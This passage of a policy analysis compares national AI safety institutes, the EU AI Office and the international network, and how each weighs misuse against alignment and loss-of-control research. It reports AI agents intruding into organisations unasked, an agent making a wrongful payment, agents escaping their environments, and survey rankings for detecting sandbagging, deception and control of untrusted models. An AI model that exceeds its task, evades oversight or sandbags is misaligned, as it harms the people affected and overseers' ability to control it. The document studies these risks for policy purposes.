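In a letter published in September and reported by The Indian Express, the institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. Other reports that month said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete.

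If the restriction applied to everyone outside the United States, Anthropic did not single out the institute, and the July incident is less likely to have been the main reason. The White House's request could explain the restriction, but The Indian Express did not report a direct link between the two.

In October Narayan said that the institute was "now conducting rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of models", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name every model under test, so it remained unclear whether Anthropic's newest one was included. Ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. Narayan said he was confident that the institute would be able to test the latest models after talks with the United States, but he cautioned that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how long any arrangement would last.

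### How voluntary access can shape priorities

A long break with Anthropic would probably damage the institute's alignment evaluations more than its tests for misuse. The institute has tested the hacking abilities of models from several American and Chinese companies, but nearly all the models in its published sabotage studies came from Anthropic, which had let it read the models' private reasoning.

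A team with only a few days of access before a release would also be tempted to start with tests that are ready to run, such as simulated network attacks, which produce a score for each attempt. An alignment evaluation may require new scenarios and a lot of careful reading.

If the White House can influence who gets access, the institute also has a reason to focus on subjects American officials value. The American centre's mandate names cyber security, biosecurity and chemical weapons, so British work on these is easier to present as useful to Washington. There is no evidence that the institute has changed its plans for this reason.

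Public criticism carries a similar risk, because a company could respond to a bad result by withholding its next model from the institute. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grew. The institute has so far still published unflattering findings, including on the simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra.

The institute's dependence on early access to new models doesn't always favour work on misuse. Without that access, it can still study alignment theory, fund outside researchers, develop control methods and test open-weight models for misuse or misalignment. If American companies stopped cooperating, the institute might do more theoretical work on alignment but test fewer of the models most likely to need testing.

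Voluntary access is least suited to the danger described in the directors' letter. Under current agreements, the institute receives models before deployment, but the letter is partly about models that companies use for months before release or never release. Harvey's proposal to make transparency a condition of operating in Britain would give the government some leverage over companies that want British customers, but it would be harder to enforce against a company that used its best model only in its own offices in California.

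## Other countries' institutes, the European Union and the international network

Most governments that have followed Britain and the United States have set up smaller bodies, which also depend on developers' goodwill. Canada and Australia have funded alignment research through the British-led Alignment Project, while Germany's new institute began with cyber security. The European Union has legal powers that none of the institutes has, and the code its regulators use lists loss of control alongside weapons and cyber attack. So far the EU has published far more about how it will test models than about what its tests have found.

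### Canada

Canada created its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025). That is C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of the British institute's budget. It shares the abbreviation CAISI with the American centre, but the two are not connected.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute briefly describes its concerns in *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. It names synthetic content, such as fake recordings used for impersonation and fraud, and systems that "may be dangerous or hinder human oversight". Fraud is misuse, and a system that hinders oversight is a step towards loss of control. Its examples do not include biological weapons or cyber attack, the two subjects that dominate the American mandate.

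More than half of the money, C$27 million, goes to a research programme at CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation that also backs the Alignment Project. CIFAR's *A year of impact for AI safety in Canada* (2026) lists bias, disinformation, cyber attacks, unreliable answers and the loss of human control over increasingly autonomous systems among the programme's subjects. *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) reports that when the programme began, its directors planned to start with known and emerging risks and leave for later the possibility that AI far more intelligent than people could threaten humanity's survival.

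The first ten grants, of C$100,000 each, mostly followed that plan. iNFOnews' *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption* mentions a tool to detect foreign interference and research on models that memorise private information. Two of the projects are closer to alignment. One looks for ways to align AI with human values, and the other, led by Yoshua Bengio, studies the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions. Two larger projects, on synthetic content in the courts and on models' bias against dialects, followed in November 2025.

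Canada's clearest commitment to alignment is the C$1 million it promised to the Alignment Project in July 2025 (Government of Canada, 2025), as much as it spent on those ten grants together. The money is apparently for Canadian researchers. Brooks (2026) reported that four Canadian projects would join the Alignment Project and receive up to C$165,000 a year each. At the full amount, they would use up C$1 million in about 18 months. The contribution also went beyond Canada's plan to begin with current risks, because much of the British agenda concerns systems that don't exist yet.

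The institute does some technical work through the National Research Council, the government's research organisation. Its 13 projects there cover deepfake detection, safe robots, the risks of autonomous agents, and benchmarks for AI models. Most of the model testing that the department described was joint work with other countries. In tests of models in several languages, led by Singapore and Britain, Canada contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. Such tests are useful against misuse because a model that refuses a harmful request in English may comply in another language. But Canada mainly funds research, and its institute, unlike Britain's, has not published a series of tests showing what the newest models can do.

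### Australia, Singapore and France

Australia's AI Safety Institute joined the Alignment Project's funders in February 2026. Three months later, it signed an agreement with UK AISI to track developments in advanced AI together, including how attackers could use it and how it could strengthen defences. The official announcement, the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* (2026), and *UK and Australia pact to address fast-moving AI security risks* (2026), from the British defence and security trade body ADS, both give cyber attack as the example. The official announcement also cites UK AISI's research on hacking to argue that the risks are urgent.

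Britain's partners are starting with cyber security, probably because a hacking test drew them to UK AISI. Liz Kendall, then the British technology secretary, said in April 2026 that many countries had become interested in the institute's work after it showed that Claude Mythos Preview could exploit security weaknesses. She wanted to work on AI security with other "middle powers", such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)). An OpenAI agent has since entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal, which gives Australia its own reason to worry about misaligned agents.

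Singapore's institute has concentrated on testing methods. In July 2026 it published advice on testing a whole AI system, meaning a model together with the tools, data and filters around it. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the advice covers realistic test environments and representative data, and recommends grading with a mix of fixed rules, language models and people. It also recommends measuring both the result and how the system reaches it. For example, an agent might book the right flight but pay from another customer's account. A test that checked only the booking would count this as a success, but alignment evaluations depend on detecting behaviour like the wrongful payment.

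France's institute, INESIA, brings together four existing public bodies and is not a separate legal entity, as Tech Policy Press' *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* explains. Its main contribution to the July publications was advice for evaluators who are short of time, computing power, access or expertise. INESIA advises them to first establish who will use the results, for which decision, and what findings would change that decision, then to run light tests and look more closely only if those reveal something.

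This is sensible advice for testing capabilities. If a model can answer none of the easy questions about pathogens, there is little point in an expensive laboratory study. But the advice could mislead an institute looking for misalignment, because a light test would probably miss rare behaviour and the institute would not test further.

Japan, South Korea and Kenya also belong to the international network of institutes, but membership alone does not show how they rank the risks of misuse and misalignment. India has an institute but is not a member of the network, and neither is China.

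### Germany

Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to set up an AI Safety and Security Institute. dpa's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026) reports that the government took the British institute as its model. The council's decision seems to refer mainly to cyber security, but officials have since promised a second phase with a broader remit, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* by Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026).

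The German institute has no organisation of its own yet. Two existing agencies share its work, and dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* describes the division. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) handles "security", which means protecting AI systems and their data from attack and misuse. The Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications and energy networks, handles "safety", which means unintended errors, such as a self-driving car noticing an obstacle too late or a medical system overlooking a tumour.

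An agent that breaks into a company unasked fits badly into this scheme. Nobody intended the break-in, so it belongs under safety, but the experts on break-ins work at the BSI. dpa-AFX noted this difficulty, citing the intrusions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Such an agent is also not much like a medical system that misses a tumour, because it may be very good at something it was never supposed to do rather than bad at its intended job. UK AISI's investigation of the July incident drew on both security staff and alignment researchers. In Germany, these two groups would for now work at different agencies.

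German officials have become more interested in loss of control since June. Invest in Berlin, a business promotion site, says the agencies examine models for cyber risks and, increasingly, for loss of control. Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, told Süddeutsche Zeitung in a September interview (*Digitalminister Wildberger fordert Regulierung für KI*) that what people do with the machines matters more in the end than the machines themselves. But he also warned about agents that escape a protected environment or start cooperating on their own, and said the technical means to control them don't yet exist. He favoured a global authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with its own technical expertise.

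The institute had produced little by late October. The BSI was discussing Anthropic's Mythos model with the company but hadn't tested the model, according to mobiFlip's *Bundesregierung*. The €250 million in that report's headline is the upper limit of a contract for secure AI platforms, not the institute's budget. The government told parliament that it had no concrete long-term plans for the institute's organisation, staffing or funding (Deutscher Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026)).

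Some groups outside the government support covering both risks. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, proposed spending €100 million over two years, partly on research to reduce critical risks of misuse and loss of control. At €50 million a year, that would be roughly two-thirds of the British institute's yearly budget. The proposals that Pralle and colleagues reviewed also cover both chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks and loss of control.

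Germany does not want its institute to regulate anyone. Interest groups argue that developers will cooperate more readily with a body that can't punish them, and they want the institute clearly separated from the two regulators that now run it. Britain's experience only partly supports this argument. UK AISI obtained early access to many models without legal powers, but then could not require access when Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 inside the United States.

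#### The agreement with Britain

Britain and Germany published the *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, available from the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce, on 30 June 2026. They agreed to share good practice in evaluation, exchange knowledge and expertise, and align their research priorities. The only specific risk in the statement is the effect of advanced AI on cyber security. Alignment research doesn't appear, although the two countries could still choose it as a shared priority.

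Wildberger added that the cooperation would respect the powers of the EU's AI Office. France and Germany announced their own partnership on AI safety and development on 17 July, to complement EU and UN arrangements, according to MLex's *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced* (2026). By then, German officials had agreed to work with two national institutes that lack the AI Office's power to compel developers.

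### The European Union's AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act of 2024. The Commission says the office can evaluate models, demand information from developers and apply sanctions. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability, according to its tender notice *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can enforce these rules from August 2026.

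The Act has covered both dangers from the start. Its introductory text mentions deliberate misuse and unintended control problems that arise when a model isn't aligned with what people intend, as well as models that copy themselves or train other models.

#### What the Code of Practice requires

The EU AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations has such risk. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 to explain how they can do this. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act in some other way.

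The Code names four risks that every developer of such a model must examine if it signs the safety and security chapter:

- **CBRN:** attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, for example because a model makes a weapon easier to build;
- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to direct, change or shut down a model, whether through misalignment, deception, self-copying or resistance to new goals;
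- **Cyber offence:** large and sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure;
- **Harmful manipulation:** persuasion or deception aimed at large populations or at people who make important decisions.

The developer has to follow the same procedure for each of these risks. It works out how the harm could come about, tests the model with up-to-date methods and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It then compares the result with limits it set in advance. If the risk is too high, the developer has to reduce it, restrict the model or hold it back. It also has to send the AI Office a report on the model before release, normally after outside evaluators have tested it too. If the model's weights get out, the developer must report the breach within five days of learning of it, whether a thief or the model itself copied the weights.

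The evidence needed differs between the four risks. For CBRN and cyber offence, a developer can measure how much help the model gives and how long its safeguards hold. Testing for manipulation requires experiments with people. For loss of control, a developer needs to know whether the model could act alone or evade oversight and whether it tends to do so, since under the Code both a model's abilities and its tendencies are sources of risk.

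The Code requires signatories to think through how they could lose control of their models even if nobody has seen that happen, whereas the American centre's mandate favours demonstrable risks. This gives work on misalignment a legal basis that it lacks in Britain and in American federal law.

Letting developers set their own limits for acceptable risk weakens the rules on loss of control. Developers must base those limits on what a model can do, and may also consider what it tends to do. A company could therefore address loss of control mainly by arguing that its model isn't capable enough to escape. UK AISI accepted such arguments for the models of 2024, but expected them to fail for more capable ones. Regulators would also struggle to set a better limit, because nobody has a reliable measure of how misaligned a model is.

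#### What the Office has commissioned

The AI Office buys much of its expertise. It offered contracts worth €9.08 million, in six lots, for help with assessing the risks of general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* lists five lots that each cover one type of risk: CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and sociotechnical risks. The sixth is for tools to test agents. Loss of control therefore has its own contract, which it has not had in any American programme, although the six lots are not necessarily equal in value.

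A consortium led by FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, won the CBRN lot. It will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of the most advanced models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. One member, SecureBio, will develop the biological tests and had earlier won a similar contract from the American centre (SecureBio, 2026). Sharing a contractor should make European and American results easier to compare, but both governments may miss whatever its tests overlook.

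The Office has more than 140 employees, of whom more than 40 work in its AI safety unit. A commissioner told the European Parliament that most of these have technical backgrounds, particularly in cyber security (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The commissioner was replying to a member who had asked, after the news about Mythos, whether the EU had enough technical capacity to enforce its rules. In July 2026 the Office was recruiting technology specialists to build benchmarks, run evaluations and investigate breaches of the Act (EU Careers, 2026). It was also still deciding what qualifications and independence to expect of outside evaluators (European Commission, *Call for participants*, 2026).

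All this is preparation, and the Office has yet to publish anything like UK AISI's reports on individual models. In June 2026 the EU was still seeking access to the most advanced models for cyber tests, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*. UK AISI, which has no legal powers, had by then tested Mythos Preview twice.

The difference is partly due to timing, since the Commission could not yet enforce the rules in June. It is also partly due to the law's scope, because the Act's duties apply mainly to models that a company offers in the EU. The Office therefore has little power over a model that a company keeps for itself or for selected American customers. If a company wants European customers, the Office has much more power over it than any institute does, and can ask about loss of control even if the company would prefer to discuss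 only cyber security.

### The international network

Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. They described themselves as technical organisations that would advance AI safety, help governments and the public understand the risks of advanced AI, and suggest solutions (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). That description covers both misuse and misalignment without prioritising either.

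Some of the network's early work was on synthetic content rather than weapons or loss of control. Canada and Australia led this research and published an agenda for it in July 2025.

The same month, UK AISI announced the results of a joint exercise in testing agents. The exercise covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber security, and aimed to improve the testing methods.

All three subjects of the exercise can involve a criminal, but an agent can cause some of the same harm without one. For example, an agent that answers a shop's email might send one customer's address to another by mistake, or because the second customer tricked it with a hidden instruction. Testers can tell these causes apart by running the same task with and without an attacker. The exercise was therefore relevant to both misuse and alignment, though none of its three subjects was whether agents go beyond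 their instructions.

#### Dropping "safety"

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its membership did not change, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name omits the word "safety", which MLex highlighted in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

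The network's new name is poor evidence of a turn towards misuse or away from alignment. Britain and the United States had both removed "safety" from their own institutes' names earlier that year, so the old name no longer described two of the network's most important members. The British press release focused more on trust and adoption than on danger, and Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, called trust "the foundation of progress". But the network tested models and compared methods both before and after the change, and the new name describes that work more accurately than the old one did.

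#### Agreeing how to measure

The network published a list of key practices and open questions in February 2026, which UK AISI introduced in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The July posts by Singapore and France, and another by Canada, took up some of those questions. The posts appeared around the time of a meeting in Seoul where the network presented its first full guidance for outside evaluators.

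The guidance advises evaluators to define what they want to find out and choose suitable benchmarks. They should keep evaluations comparable, for instance by recording the settings under which a model produced its answers and the criteria for scoring them. They should also try repeatedly to draw out a model's abilities, keep proper logs and check for common faults.

Good logs help with both risks, as UK AISI's work on cheating and on the July incident showed. Comparable test settings also matter for both, because two countries that set different token limits for the same model could report very different abilities.

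The advice on drawing out a model's abilities is more useful for testing misuse than alignment. A tester who wants to know the worst a criminal could do with a model should push it as hard as possible. In an alignment evaluation, the same pressure can spoil the result, because the tester wants to know what the model does without it. An institute could therefore follow this advice perfectly and learn nothing about misalignment.

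Members also can't share everything. In its July post, the Canadian institute argued for stating an evaluation's purpose and methods clearly but withholding sensitive CBRN and cyber data and details of jailbreaks. Publishing such details could help attackers or let developers train on the answers. Alignment evaluations contain less that is dangerous to publish, so ten governments may find it easier to work openly on them than on biological evaluations, whichever each considers more urgent.

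A shared focus on measurement lets the members cooperate without agreeing on which risk comes first. This is useful in a group that includes an American centre with a national security mandate and a Canadian institute that funds research on dialect bias. Each member still has to choose its own priorities, however. France advises institutes to start with the decision their results will inform, and deciding whether to release a biology model requires different tests from deciding whether to let agents work unsupervised. The network plans to give particular attention next to agents, where misuse and alignment risks overlap most.

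| Body | Risks or subjects it names | Tests | Grants | Powers over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Synthetic content, fraud, systems that hinder oversight | Mostly joint tests, including in several languages | C$27 million programme; C$1 million for alignment | None |
| Australia | Advanced AI, with cyber attack as the example in its British agreement | Shared research with UK AISI planned | Backs the Alignment Project | None |
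| Singapore | Whole AI systems and agents | Co-led the multilingual tests | No alignment grant announced | None |
| France | Evaluation and security | Advice on choosing tests | No alignment grant announced | None; not a separate legal entity |
| Germany | Cyber security first; a broader remit promised | None of Mythos by October 2026 | No long-term budget | None for the institute |
| EU AI Office | CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence, manipulation | Contracts worth €9.08 million | Buys research instead of giving alignment grants | Can demand information, evaluate and restrict models, and seek fines |
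| International network | Measurement of advanced AI | Joint tests, including agents in July 2025 | None | None |

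## The arguments for putting misuse first and for funding alignment

People who want government institutes to put misuse first point mainly to what governments know about weapons and attackers, while those who want public money for alignment point mainly to what AI companies leave undone. An institute can use its own staff to test for misuse and pay outsiders to do alignment research, so the two arguments conflict less than they seem to. But both kinds of work are paid for from one budget, and the researchers who review alignment proposals could be testing models instead.

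### The case for misuse first

Intelligence agencies track hostile states and terrorist groups, and government laboratories know which steps in making a weapon most people fail at. An AI company can check whether its model explains a laboratory technique correctly, but often not whether that technique was the real obstacle for attackers, because the people who know must keep it secret.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments share classified threat intelligence with AI companies and pay for security measures that no single company could justify commercially. Its priorities are drawn from more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and research. Several authors disclose that they work for firms that could profit from such spending.

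The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argues that the American centre needs enough staff to keep the government from being caught by surprise, as it was in 2026. After Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out that year, the White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the cyber security agency CISA still had no access to Mythos. Officials had heard warnings for more than a year that AI was approaching these models' level of hacking ability.

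Tests for misuse also produce results that officials can use quickly. If a test shows that a model can take over a weakly defended company network, a government can tell hospitals and power companies which systems to fix first. A proof about training AI models to debate honestly doesn't give a minister anything to act on this year.

### The case for funding alignment

A company that discovers a better way to align AI pays the whole cost, but its rivals benefit once it publishes. If it keeps the method secret, the rivals' systems stay less safe, and an accident with one of those systems could hurt everybody. Companies therefore have reason to spend less on alignment than the public would want.

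In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked for signs of this in 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39%, dealt with better ways of using human feedback in training, which can make a chatbot more useful as well as safer. Only one paper was about *model organisms*, models that researchers deliberately make misbehave so they can test remedies on them. None was about dangers from AI systems interacting with each other, or about controlling misaligned models.

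Delaney and colleagues expected companies to still have little incentive to study model organisms, interacting AI systems and designs that are safe from the start. They thought progress in these areas could be slow without outside funding. Their count is two years old and excludes work the companies did not publish.

Alignment research is also slow. UK AISI's alignment team assumes that no known technical measure is reliable beyond AGI. It wants theory, experiments and engineering to develop together, because a proof is of little use until somebody can run the method efficiently. If the team is right, a government that waits for a disaster before it pays for alignment will have no finished method to adopt. Digital Watch's *Alignment Project to tackle safety risks of advanced AI systems* quotes Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, calling alignment "one of the most urgent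 and under-resourced challenges of our time".

Another argument is that developers shouldn't be the only judges of their own systems. A company that has spent heavily on a model has a reason to accept weak evidence that the model is safe. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, point out that a developer may gain from understating what its model can do, if that helps it meet a regulator's standards. This is a good argument for independent institutes, but it applies to misuse testing as much as to alignment.

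The most ambitious proposal for public funding came from Philip Fox of the KIRA Center, a think tank in Berlin. In *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (2025), he estimated that the world spends less than $400 million a year on alignment. He added $100 million for government institutes to another researcher's estimate of $176 million for everyone else, then left a generous margin for error. He calculated that 11 countries that have or have promised institutes could raise the total almost tenfold by putting 1% of their government research spending into a shared fund.

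Fox's definition of alignment includes control and resistance to jailbreaks, so his total includes some work against misuse. He also concedes that aligning very advanced AI may be impossible, but argues that governments would still learn something important from a serious attempt that failed.

### The case against choosing

Some proposals would have one institute work on both misuse and alignment. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a policy memo by a Federation of American Scientists fellow, proposes a much larger centre than CAISI, which had $10 million a year at the time. The new centre, called CAISI+, would test models for dangerous abilities and for deception or power-seeking, fund research on alignment and control, and warn the president directly in an emergency.

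The specialists whom Gekker and colleagues consulted also gave high priority to measures that would help with both misuse and misalignment. They ranked permission rules for AI agents third in importance. If a company lets its coding agent read the payroll files but not change them, the rule limits the damage whether a criminal has slipped the agent a hidden instruction or the agent has exceeded its task unprompted. The specialists ranked the study of AI systems that attack their own infrastructure fifth in cost-effectiveness.

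### Which danger comes first?

One argument for putting misuse first is that criminals and hostile states already attack computer networks, whereas an AI system escaping human control for good is still a forecast. The incidents of 2026 weakened this argument, because AI agents attacked real organisations without anyone telling them to, but didn't refute it, because the people in charge were able to stop the agents.

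Even if misuse becomes a serious danger before loss of control does, alignment research may have to start first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a serious AI-assisted attack becomes possible in two years and defences take one year to build. Loss of control becomes possible in six years, and the research to prevent it takes eight. Work on the defences could then wait a year, but alignment research would already be two years behind.

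Fast progress complicates this reply. If loss of control could come in two years, an eight-year research programme would finish too late to prevent it, and the money would do more good in control research or monitoring. Someone who expects rapid progress therefore has more reason to work on misalignment but less reason to fund the slowest research on it. That research could still be worth funding if AI systems could do much of the theoretical work themselves, as Irving's new organisation hopes.

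### What 53 specialists thought

O'Brien and colleagues asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research between December 2024 and March 2025. They invited 515 people, and 53 answered. Respondents chose the fields they knew and rated each area from 1 to 5 on two statements:

- **Importance:** solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage;
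- **Tractability:** an extra $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress.

Each area's score, out of 25, is the product of its two averages. The ranking covers the 76 areas that had at least three ratings for each average, and the table gives a selection.

| Research area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Score | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 2 | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
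| Tests for deception, scheming, awareness of being tested, and persuasion | 3 | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| Cyber tests | 5 | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |
| Finding hidden abilities, including sandbagging | 6 | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 | 16 |
| Control of untrusted models | 15 | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 | 4 |
| Model organisms | 22 | 4.07 | 3.86 | 15.70 | 14 |
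| Debate | 32 | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.35 | 10 |
| Defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections | 51 | 3.75 | 3.25 | 12.19 | 4 |

The ranking favours neither misuse nor misalignment. Tests for weapons and tests for deception are almost level near the top, and debate, an alignment method, scored higher than defences against jailbreaks. Testing and monitoring generally rank above theory. The two lowest areas concern how optimisers behave and what solutions training can reach, which is close to the subject of the Stanford project that UK AISI funded.

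Small changes in the answers would have moved some areas several places in the ranking. Three people rated the importance of weapons tests. If one of them had given one point less, the score would have been 18.78 and weapons tests would have dropped from second to fifth. Different people also rated different areas, so a high rank may partly reflect specialists' enthusiasm for their own subject.

The question about tractability also put slow research at a disadvantage, as the authors acknowledge. A mathematician could reasonably think debate is vital and still doubt that two years would bring measurable progress. The survey can therefore help decide how to spend a small, short grant, but it gives little reason to reject a ten-year programme. It also predates the 2026 incidents, which might have changed some answers.

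### What a government does better

A government's main advantage in work on misuse is secret knowledge, and it also has secure premises in which to use it. The Federation of American Scientists' memo gives nuclear weapons design as an example, because tests on it need data that no ordinary company is allowed to hold.

Alignment research needs few such secrets. OpenAI supports outside work on theory, but argues that AI companies are best placed to do the alignment research that requires the newest models and a lot of computing power. On this view, a government institute should do little of the research itself, but it can fund and coordinate the outside work. UK AISI's alignment team adds that researchers can tackle most of its open questions separately and in parallel, which makes the questions suitable for grants.

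Public funding can also duplicate what companies already do, as Delaney and colleagues warn. They put debate, which the British fund supports, in the category on which companies had published the most. But they also observed that debate was too undeveloped to improve current products, so companies gained less from it than from other feedback methods. Debate is therefore a better use of public money than its category suggests.

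The most direct criticism of the institute as a funder came in November 2026. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argued that the institute should rely less on testing models before release. The institute had just lost early access to new American models for 17 days, and could lose it again. Relying less on this testing would free some staff, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri warned against overstretching them and gave "becoming a research funder" as an example of what to avoid.

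They proposed three directions for the institute's work, including these two:

- The institute would help build a British industry that tests AI systems for customers. It would maintain Inspect, its free testing software, and help set requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure. The national accreditation service could then certify those firms.
- It would also draw up a research agenda on neglected international problems, such as how to identify AI agents and trace their actions. Such tracing could have told Sinan Can Demir, the student who confronted the institute's agent in July, whose agent it was.

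A testing industry could help with both risks, but few customers are likely to pay for research on systems that don't exist yet. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to help choose research priorities and lend its experts to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which already contributes to the Alignment Project. So they accept state funding for the research but object to the institute acting as the funder. If the agency took over the grants, alignment research could keep its public money while the institute's staff spent less time on applications.

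When the fund launched, City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* reported that the institute's tests suffered because it lacked direct access to models' weights and training data, and that the government risked overstating the access companies gave voluntarily. The lack of access limits alignment research more than hacking tests, because testers can measure an attack from outside a model but need its weights to look inside it for signs of deception.

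### How far the work overlaps

Success in alignment could make misuse easier. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that misaligned AGI could cause a catastrophe, but that aligned AGI could also help people cause one. A system that reliably does what its operator wants would be more useful to someone who wants to kill people. The paper says many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, although some methods could in principle avoid this.

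Safety research can also make a model more useful to people who misuse it. Delaney and colleagues note that training on human feedback, which researchers first developed for safety, also made chatbots more helpful. A more helpful chatbot gives better answers to a student and, if its refusals fail, to a fraudster.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider resistance to attack, control methods and especially good governance essential for preventing misuse of aligned AGI. Their argument therefore supports funding these safeguards alongside alignment rather than ending alignment funding. It also counts against a simple version of the overlap argument, that any progress on one risk helps with the other.

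Misuse and alignment work overlap most in testing and monitoring. Detecting sandbagging, for example, helps with both. More survey respondents rated this area than any other, and they agreed closely about it. The two overlap little in their most specialized work. A laboratory that studies pathogens contributes nothing to the theory of debate, and few people could do both jobs.

### Alignment in a small budget

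The Institute for Progress's estimates for CAISI, the American centre, suggest that a budget cut would reduce its work on misuse and its work on alignment by different amounts. If the same work served both, the cut would reduce them about equally. The Institute for Progress priced a "limited" and an "equipped" version of CAISI, based on the tasks that the Trump administration had given the centre. The table shows both versions alongside the Federation of American Scientists' proposal.

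| Version of the centre | Yearly cost | Work on misuse | Work on misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited (Institute for Progress) | $26 million | Basic tests of new models for weapons and cyber dangers | No capacity for joint research with DARPA |
| Equipped (Institute for Progress) | $84 million | Wider and more frequent tests | A small team to work with DARPA |
| CAISI+ (Federation of American Scientists) | $67–155 million | 25–35% of staff in security operations, including tests for misuse | Part of the 40–60% of staff in technical research |

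In the limited version, the centre would keep its weapons tests but lose its part in the DARPA-led research on interpretability, control and robustness. Even in the equipped version, the budget line that includes this research is $3.5 million, or 4% of the total.

The Institute for Progress estimated the cost of an existing list of tasks, which included little about alignment. It also kept its staffing estimates low for some open research problems, such as detecting backdoors, because people outside government can do much of that work. The Institute doesn't argue that alignment matters less, but its figures show that an institute with a security mandate would probably give up alignment work first.

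The Federation of American Scientists' memo addresses this by making alignment part of the centre's stated purpose. But the technical research group would also run evaluations, and the memo sets no minimum for the group's alignment work, so a director under pressure could still move researchers to work on misuse.

CAISI+ would also cost $155–275 million to set up. The plan includes a small computing cluster of perhaps 128 to 512 advanced processors, secure enough to keep out a hostile state's spies. Developers could then let the government hold a model's weights. This would answer City AM's criticism for both misuse and alignment, since testers could remove a model's refusals and examine its internal workings. It would work only if developers agreed to hand over the weights or the law required it. The memo recommends that the White House study whether the government needs new legal powers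 for this.

### Does a security label protect alignment work?

Politicians who disagree about AI regulation can still agree on stopping attacks. When the American institute became CAISI, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the continuation of its "core mission under a new name" as a sign of bipartisan support (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Fox recommended a national security focus for the same reason, and included loss of control among the threats that everyone wants to prevent.

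The British government justified its alignment fund on security grounds. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Leads the Way with £15m AI Alignment Project*, Peter Kyle presented alignment as part of "safeguarding our national security". UK AISI's alignment team also describes its subject as risks to "safety and security" from AI systems that are not under human control.

But security officials are used to threats that come from an adversary, and a misaligned model may cause harm without one. They are also used to secrecy, which would hinder alignment research. The Alignment Project drew applications from 42 countries, and few of the applicants could have joined a classified programme.

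The British and American governments both adopted the language of security in 2025. Transformer noted that the White House had called for research funding similar to the Alignment Project's only a week before Britain launched the fund. Britain then awarded 60 grants, while no comparable American programme is on public record. Judging by this rough comparison, a dedicated team and a separate budget seem to matter more for alignment work than the security label does.

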